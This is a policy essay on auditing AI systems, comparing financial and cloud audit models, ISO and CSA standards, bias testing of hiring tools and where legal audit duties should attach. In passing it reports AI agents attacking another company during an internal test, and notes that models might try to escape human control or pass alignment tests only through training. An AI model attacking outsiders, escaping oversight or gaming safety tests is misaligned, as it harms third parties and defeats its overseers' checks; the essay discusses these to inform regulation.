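Financial auditing also supports keeping the last row separate. An auditor must check some of the figures in the accounts directly, however good the company's controls are. For a hiring tool, the equivalent is counting who gets an interview. The PCAOB also warns that an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts can't conclude from this that a control works. Likewise, a good impact ratio doesn't show that the vendor would notice a harmful update.

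Another rule worth copying applies when a provider's auditor discovers an error that may affect customers. The auditor must find out whether the provider has told them. If the provider refuses to tell them, the auditor goes to the provider's audit committee and, if that fails, considers resigning. Under a similar rule for AI, an auditor who discovered that a model update marked down older applicants would have to ask whether the developer had warned the vendors that use the model for hiring.

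Auditors don't always follow the rules on relying on a provider's report. The Center for Audit Quality's *B/D Alert #5* (2017) lists faults that PCAOB inspectors found in audits of brokers and dealers. Some auditors obtained a provider's report but never evaluated it. Others didn't test the controls the customer was supposed to run, get evidence about the provider's own suppliers, or address a gap between the period the report covered and the period under audit. The alert gives no counts, so these faults may be uncommon, but they occurred in a long-established profession whose work a regulator inspects.

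### Dividing controls between developer, vendor and employer

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, has drawn up the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of controls for the whole AI supply chain. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix assigns each control to one kind of company or shares it among several. The CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles.

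| Role | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer |
| Orchestrated service provider | A platform through which the vendor reaches the model, if it uses one |
| Application provider | The vendor |
| AI customer | The employer |
| Cloud service provider | The company whose servers run the model or the tool |

Auditors can check the same control differently depending on a company's role. Model providers and application providers, for instance, both need an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the auditor confirm that the assessment covered the training systems and the flow of data into them. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has the auditor look at the parts of the application that users see and the software behind them.

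The guidelines also cover model changes. The developer's auditor checks that the developer has rules on which updates, retraining or changes of use trigger an audit, and that it documents how each version differs from the last. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the employer's auditor asks how the employer stays confident in the tool after such changes. If all three companies in the hiring example adopted the matrix, an auditor could follow a change from the developer's records to the employer's response.

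The matrix is less help in deciding whether a tool is fair. Under its "Bias and Fairness Assessment" control, the developer's auditor takes a sample of models and confirms that each was assessed for bias before release, but the control doesn't set a result the models have to reach. Companies can also enter CSA's public registry by filling in a questionnaire about themselves, so a buyer who finds a vendor there should check whether anyone else has examined its answers.

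### What ISO certificates cover

Two international standards cover how a company manages AI and who may certify the company. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's AI policies and objectives and its processes for achieving them. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* says the standard governs how an organisation manages AI, "not the safety of any individual model". A certified vendor could therefore still sell a tool that marks down older applicants.

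The certificate may not cover the part of the company that matters to the buyer. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can count as the organisation under the standard. A vendor that relies on a developer's certificate should therefore check that it covers the team responsible for the model. BSI, a standards and certification body, says the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any particular regulation.

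ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers certifiers' impartiality and competence, how long audits should take, regular surveillance and special audits. The final draft (ISO, 2025) barred certifiers from advising their clients on AI management or doing their internal audits, even under another name. It also required certifiers to know the client's field and the AI techniques involved, which for the hiring vendor would mean recruitment and language models. California's register does not require auditors to be matched to subjects before they start work.

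The draft also barred certifiers from recommending specific solutions. California's rules call for an auditor to describe, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency, so the same report might not satisfy both. Anyone who wants one set of independence rules for all AI audits will have to choose between them.

The standards do allow one form of reliance, in which a body that certifies products uses a company's 42001 certificate instead of examining the management system again. The body would still have to test the product, and neither 42001 nor 42006 provides a pass mark for bias or a test of dangerous capabilities.

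### Where the comparison with cloud security fails

If a cloud provider encrypts its disks properly, every customer whose data is on those disks benefits. The parts of security that vary between customers, such as who has an administrator's password, are fairly easy to list in advance. But bias in a hiring tool changes with each vendor's settings and each employer's applicants, so the tool's auditor can't reuse a selection rate from even a thorough audit of the underlying model.

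Dangerous capabilities are more like security, because they carry over more readily from a model to the products built on it. A vendor's auditor could reasonably rely on the model developer's tests for these capabilities and focus on whatever the vendor has added or unlocked.

Carve-outs cause a different problem, because each auditor may assume that another is covering a risk. The developer's auditor might examine security and catastrophic misuse, while the vendor's auditor carves out the model. In New York, the employer's auditor calculates ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. All three could miss a model update that lowered older applicants' scores, even if every report accurately described what its auditor had examined.

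A financial audit has some protection against this, because one auditor gives an opinion on the company's accounts as a whole and must consider any outsourced work that matters to those accounts. A cloud customer who reads a SOC 2 report often has no such auditor. The Journal of Accountancy notes that obtaining a report doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility for the risk. AI laws mostly follow this weaker arrangement, since none of the laws on hiring tools or frontier models described so far makes one auditor responsible for the whole chain.

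The accounting profession has a stricter model in its separate examination of a company's cybersecurity programme. Management is responsible for all the programme's controls, including those that other companies run, and has to describe them all. The US Department of Labor (2022) published a comparison of this examination with SOC 2, where management can choose a carve-out. A hiring law could borrow the idea by making the vendor list each important risk, who last examined it and for which version of the model. Anyone reading the list could then see if nobody had examined age bias, for example.

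### Between one report and the next

Azure's auditor reports twice a year, once on the 12 months ending 31 March and once on the 12 months ending 30 September. Each report comes out about six weeks after the period ends, so on 1 November the newest report a customer can read covers controls only up to 31 March.

Microsoft covers part of the gap with quarterly bridge letters. By 1 November, customers have letters for April to September, but they don't get one covering October until January. The provider's management issues these letters, not its auditor, so the customer's auditor shouldn't accept one as sufficient evidence. Under the PCAOB's rules, when a significant time has passed since the tests, the customer's auditor asks what has changed at the provider. Whether the auditor needs more evidence depends on how long the gap is, how important the service is, what errors have been found and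 how significant the changes are.

A developer may replace a general-purpose model within seven months. For a hiring tool, a bridge letter would be most useful if it gave the exact model version and the date of every change, so that these could be checked against the vendor's logs.

Once financial auditors have tested an automated control, they can sometimes use that test as a baseline in later years instead of repeating it, provided they verify that the control is the same and that the company still manages software changes properly. The control may also depend on other data. For example, a program that calculates interest can go wrong if someone alters the table of rates.

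A hiring tool has more of these dependencies. The vendor may rewrite the model's instructions or the employer may add a criterion while the model's weights stay the same. If nothing in the tool has changed, the auditor could skip repeating tests on a fixed set of résumés but would still need to recalculate selection rates, because the applicants will have changed.

### What should trigger a new audit

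A fixed yearly audit is too slow for a vendor that changes models in March and too expensive if every small correction requires a full repeat. A better rule would match the work to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| None since the last audit | Confirm the versions and settings, and calculate selection rates for the new applicants |
| The employer moves its cut-off | Recalculate the ratios from scores already on file |
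| The employer starts using the tool for a different kind of job | Test résumés for that job, then calculate selection rates once people have applied |
| The vendor rewrites its instructions or changes the form of output | Repeat the bias and accuracy tests on the finished tool |
| The developer updates the model | Run the same tests on the old and new versions before switching, with a full audit if the results differ by more than a limit set in advance |
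| The vendor moves to another developer's model | Audit the whole tool again and review the new developer's security report |
| A complaint or an unexplained shift in results | Investigate at once, even if no company has announced a change |

Updates need testing before the switch because a problem can take many real applicants to detect. Suppose a tool advances 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women. With equal numbers of men and women, an employer would need about 2,700 applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that gap from random variation, so the employer with two thousand applicants could fill its vacancy without detecting it.

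A fixed set of résumés gives a faster answer if it is large enough. If the vendor runs 2,000 résumés through the new version, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, the name might change the decision for 60 of them, with 42 of those changes favouring the man. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3 per cent of the time. With 200 résumés and the same rates, the name would change about six decisions, perhaps four in the man's favour and two in the woman's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 69 per cent of the time, so the vendor would probably dismiss it.

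The gap in the larger test is 1.2 percentage points. If the tool advances 10 per cent of résumés overall, the woman's impact ratio is about 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, so a trigger based only on that rule would miss the change. The vendor should also compare the new version's result with the old version's, and set the threshold for a full audit before it sees either result.

Vendors can make this comparison only while the old version is still available. A developer that wants vendors to test updates before adopting them should therefore keep both versions available long enough for them to finish testing, and its auditor could check that it does.

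## Where the duty to be audited should attach: the cases compared

Rules about when to repeat an audit are useful only once lawmakers have decided which company must be audited. The laws and tests described so far differ on which company that should be, and on almost everything else.

| Case | Trigger | What the examiner looks at | Who pays | Conclusion | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | An employer gives a tool enough weight in its decisions | One tool's selection rates | Employer or vendor | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Age, disability, each employer's cut-off |
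| Bias experiments on models | Researchers' choice | The model's answers to set tasks | Researchers and their funders | How the model treats groups in those tasks | Finished tools with other settings |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own policy | The model and its safeguards | Mostly OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity, released with restrictions | What vendors' products add |
| Illinois's frontier law | Training computation and revenue | The developer's controls and compliance | Developer | Whether it "substantially complied" | Weak frameworks, bias |
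| EU rules for the most capable models | Training computation or designation | The model and how the developer manages its risks | Developer | The developer's own judgement of the risk | Bias in particular uses, much internal testing |
| EU rules for hiring tools, from December 2027 | Selling a tool for a high-risk use | The tool and the vendor's quality management | Vendor | The vendor's declaration that it complies | Outside checks, each employer's outcomes |
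| Singapore's pilot | Companies volunteer | The finished application | Deployer and tester both give staff time | A private result | Risks the deployer left out, rare failures |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Operating such a chatbot | Child-safety policies and practices | Presumably the operator | Whether the operator set them up and followed them | Harms to adults |

No one listed in the table has to trace a fault all the way from the model to the person it harms. Lawmakers who want to improve on this can choose from four broad approaches. Most supporters of each approach write about regulation in general and say little about audits, but the choice of whom to regulate largely determines whom an auditor can examine.

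### Regulating uses only

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI and avoid broad requirements on development. It cites the internet as a precedent, where laws applied to browsers and websites instead of the underlying protocols. It also argues that rules on building models would favour large companies over the small ones it calls "Little Tech". The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how AI is regulated.

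Jeremy Howard, who wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes a better argument in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He compares a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. He would regulate applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, where mistakes do the most damage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that testing a model before release would require anticipating every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet.

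The approach also has some academic support. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks rules on domestic applications are broadly feasible but expects verification to be a problem for rules on frontier development.

The evidence on hiring supports this position. Tests of a model poorly predicted bias in realistic tasks, and the results changed with the employer's details and cut-off. But regulating uses is probably not the lighter option. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it can be just as onerous as regulating models, and often more so, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting AI, which also hurts developers.

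The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case for this position. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, before there was any product or customer for a regulator to examine. Howard's comparison with a calculator also fails here, because a calculator doesn't harm outsiders while its maker is testing it.

### Regulating models above a threshold

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and co-authors made an early case for regulating the most capable models and called for outside scrutiny of them before release. The idea has since gained support in the industry. Rubio-Licht reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

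Lawmakers then have to define "most capable", and they have mostly used training computation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, computation correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure and verify. CSET also notes that training the models that use the most computation costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could anticipate a large training run because it needed scarce chips and a lot of energy.

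Those reasons have weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less computation than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed that month. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and such models do better when they have more time to reason, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure.

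Developers can also count the computation in different ways. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the successful training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on a failed one and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic training data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered by a 10²⁶ threshold if everything counts, but it is well below the threshold if only the successful run does. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, and some developers to exploit the differences.

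The Hugging Face incident is awkward for this position too, because a test required before release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the activity. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), which Anderljung co-wrote, argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company.

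### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on the size of their AI effort, measured for example by annual spending on research or computing. They compare this with financial services and insurance, where products change quickly and US regulators supervise the firm. A duty on the company can cover matters that model tests would miss, such as how the company protects secret algorithms or watches for insider sabotage.

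They also think a frontier law should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. Dangerous properties are likely to appear while a model is in training, so someone has to be able to inspect the company before there is a product to test. The Hugging Face incident fits this argument well.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favours aiming policy at the companies that build models and at whoever controls data and computing power. Leicht fears that treating AI as an ordinary product would lead to "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young". California's exemption for licensed accountants gives that fear some basis.

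Illinois has the closest thing to such an audit, but its auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, which is the main difficulty. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes New York's frontier law for the same reason. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, though a federal draft from June 2026 came close by asking auditors to judge adequacy. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the duties open, so this isn't an objection to regulating companies as such. But a law that picks the right company to audit also needs an adequate standard to audit it against.

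The approach also leaves out most discrimination by AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and a vendor that rents a model for a hiring tool would be far too small for their law to cover.

### Attaching duties at several points

Mökander and colleagues' three-layer blueprint is the most developed proposal for auditing the model, the application and the company. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers later spread duties along the AI supply chain, though mostly without requiring outside auditors. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) had criticised lawmakers drafting the Act for focusing on a type of model and neglecting how companies deploy high-risk models. The final Act covers both.

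Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, do not take a side, but their advice supports a similar conclusion. They tell policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then find whoever is best placed to prevent it. Since AI causes many kinds of harm, the company best placed to prevent them will often differ from one harm to another.

Giving several companies duties doesn't necessarily make any of them responsible for the result. In the European example of a bias found late, all three companies could have met their legal duties and the older applicants would still have lost their interviews.

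### Who can see a problem and who can fix it

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the right place to intervene depends on how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. They apply this to the whole supply chain, from chip makers to users, but it also helps in choosing whether to audit a developer or an employer. Someone can recognise a working attack on a browser without knowing who will use it, but to recognise an unfair hiring process they need to know who applied and who got an interview.

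Evidence of bias is split between the employer's outcomes, the vendor's settings and the developer's record of model changes. A law that covers only the use of AI reaches the outcomes, which are the best evidence that a problem exists, but may not reach the cause. A law that covers only models or developers may reach the cause but miss the outcomes.

Who can fix a problem also depends on its cause. An employer can move a cut-off and a vendor can rewrite instructions, but only the developer can retrain a closed model. Curl and Rozenshtein draw on tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Under the principle they use, responsibility should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. They admit that people will disagree about who that is. For example, if a chatbot gives someone false medical information, the developer could have trained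 it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the answer and the user could have checked it.

For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the principle may point to the end user, who chooses to do harm. That makes sense for punishing a fraudster, but it doesn't help in deciding whom to audit, because an attacker won't commission an audit. With a closed model, the developer is usually the next best choice, since it can restrict access, monitor accounts or delay release.

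### How many audits, and how easily companies avoid them

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US companies at the frontier. Even if each audit took 10,000 hours, auditing ten companies would take 100,000 hours. Testing 10,000 applications would take five to ten times as long, at the 50 to 100 hours that many of Singapore's tests took. Auditing every employer that uses a hiring tool would multiply the hours again, though much of that work is only counting.

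There are fewer developers than deployers, which is a reason for regulators to audit developers, but only for harms that an audit of the developer can find. Ten excellent audits of frontier companies would not reveal, for example, that one employer's hiring cut-off excludes most women.

How easily companies can avoid a duty depends as much on how lawmakers write its trigger as on where they attach it. New York's employers can decide that a tool's score doesn't carry enough weight in their hiring decisions for the law to apply, while the EU's rule on hiring tools is harder to escape because it depends on the tool's purpose. Developers can keep a model just under a computation threshold or argue about which computation counts toward it. A spending threshold is harder to avoid, but it misses a small company that modifies a powerful model it downloaded. Where several companies share duties, one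 can use its contracts to shift them to another. In Europe, for example, a chatbot's maker can do this by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on deterrence that found the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. In New York, most of the test complaints about hiring tools never reached the department responsible, so doubling the fine would probably have changed less than making sure complaints got there.

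### A biased hiring tool and an attack on a power company

Suppose a developer updates its model, and a hiring tool built on that model starts rejecting more applicants over 50. Separately, suppose a criminal group uses the same model through several accounts to break into a power company and cut off a city's electricity.

| Whom the law covers | Applicants over 50 | Attack on the power company |
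|---|---|---|
| Deployers, for particular uses | An auditor can find the gap if the law covers age and the employer has the records, but may not learn the cause | The attack is already a crime, and there may be no product or deployer to audit |
| Developers, for models above a threshold | A test that changes graduation dates might find the gap, if it resembles the vendor's settings | Tests before release would probably reveal the ability, unless the model is under the threshold |
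| Large developers, as companies | The auditor has little reason to look, though a law could require the developer to warn vendors about updates | The auditor can check whether access controls and account monitoring work |
| Companies at several points | The vendor finds the gap with the employer's records, and the developer helps to trace it | The developer tests and monitors, and vendors report suspicious use |

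In the hiring case, the main duty is best placed on the vendor, which can test for age bias in advance, run the old and new models side by side, and change the tool. But it needs the employer's data on hiring outcomes, and it needs the developer to give notice of updates and help trace faults. Without a right to both, the vendor would be much like New York's employers, who answer for software they can't inspect.

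In the cyberattack case, the developer should bear the main duty to be audited, and the audit should cover both the model and the company. Testing the model shows what an attacker could do with it, and examining the company shows whether anyone there would notice the linked accounts. Spending or revenue is a sensible main trigger for the duty, as long as regulators can also designate a dangerous model from a smaller company for audit.

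None of the four approaches would do much if the group had downloaded an open-weight model from a developer abroad, and the power company would have to rely on its own defences. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible anyway, because restricting a capability also restricts its good uses and gives people a reason to find workarounds.

### When the audit does not fit the harm

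A law can impose a duty that a company is able to carry out but that does not reduce the harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch. They ask whether complying with a rule would be likely to reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether companies could comply at all.

Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In 2010, a breakthrough in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would build dangerous viruses at home. Those fears did not come true, and Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in early warnings about language models. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those chatbots gave in a widely reported study. They argue that if information is easy to get, governments might achieve more by controlling laboratories and the supply of raw materials than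 by restricting models.

The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four expert-based thresholds for practical laboratory knowledge. But the question about mismatch is still a good one, because an audit of Astra can't check whether a company that sells synthetic DNA screens its customers. A government worried about biological weapons therefore needs rules for those companies as well.

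The mismatch is easier to see in hiring. The pymetrics software rejected some applicants everywhere they applied, but it wasn't a language model, so a threshold based on training computation would have missed it. New York audited the right product, but with a measure that a random-number generator could pass. Guha and colleagues also suggest that reforming other laws is sometimes better than writing new ones for AI. If US courts hold vendors liable for discrimination, as Derek Mobley wants, vendors may test for age bias without an audit law.

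A second problem, which Guha and colleagues call value conflict, arises when a law's goals interfere with each other. For example, tests for racial bias need the kind of personal data that privacy law restricts. A law that simply requires "fair and private" AI leaves auditors to settle the conflict themselves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, applies similar reasoning to outside audits. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. These warnings are useful tests for any audit law. New York's law neglects at least some of the harms that affect people most, and CDT judges that it was "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change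 employer behavior". Illinois's law better addresses how risks arise, because its auditor has to examine how a company makes decisions, but it leaves out discrimination.

CDT also wants audits to have consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An audit law should therefore set a deadline for fixing serious faults and give a regulator the power to stop the use or release if the company misses it.

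### One law for both kinds of harm?

Since the two harms need different audits, lawmakers could write two laws, or put both duties in one law with common rules on registration, independence and record-keeping.

People concerned with present harms have reason to want a joint law. Broadband Breakfast reports CDT's concern that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. If Congress passes a law on catastrophe alone, it may consider AI dealt with, and job applicants could wait years for protection. CDT also warns of capture, in which companies gain influence over those meant to check them, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors.

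Even careful proposals tend to be narrow. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. This list is reasonable for a paper on internal use, but evaluators following it would not test a hiring tool.

Those who worry most about catastrophe complain instead that even the audits aimed at their concerns are too weak. ARI points out that no outside standard stopped the three leading developers from weakening or working around their own safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors yet know how to assess these risks. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. On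 this view, requiring discrimination audits in the same law could distract a small group of specialists from a problem they haven't solved and may not get a second chance to solve.

A joint law might be easier to pass. California's legislators removed audits from several AI bills but passed them for chatbots that children use, which suggests that audit duties are more likely to pass when they address harms voters recognise than when they address distant ones. A joint law could also unite civil rights groups, parents and safety researchers behind it. However, it would face more opponents, because employers and recruiting-software companies have no reason to lobby against a bill limited to frontier developers.

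Common rules would also save work, and they could be stricter than today's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies they examine, keep full editorial control and are open about their access. Neither Illinois nor New York clearly requires this much of its auditors.

A joint law on catastrophic risk and discrimination could lead auditors to check one of them only superficially. Suppose the law has 20 requirements, 19 on catastrophic risk and one on discrimination, and an auditor must decide whether a company has "substantially complied". A developer that ignores the discrimination requirement but meets the other 19 has met 95 per cent of the requirements, and the auditor might well pass it. Catastrophic risk could also get too little scrutiny if a firm that specialises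 in impact ratios spent only an afternoon on a frontier model's safeguards.

Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring a separate conclusion for each kind of harm, so that good results on one can't make up for bad results on the other. The open letter also calls for companies to bring in several evaluation organisations, each expert in a particular risk. A joint law could likewise let different auditors sign different parts of the report.

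The standards for bias audits and frontier audits would have to stay separate. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should define an adequate AI audit. A definition loose enough to cover both a résumé screener and a frontier developer would probably be too vague to require much of either. California would do better to define an adequate bias audit now, because auditors already know how to count selection rates and test paired résumés, and to revise its standard for frontier audits as the methods improve.
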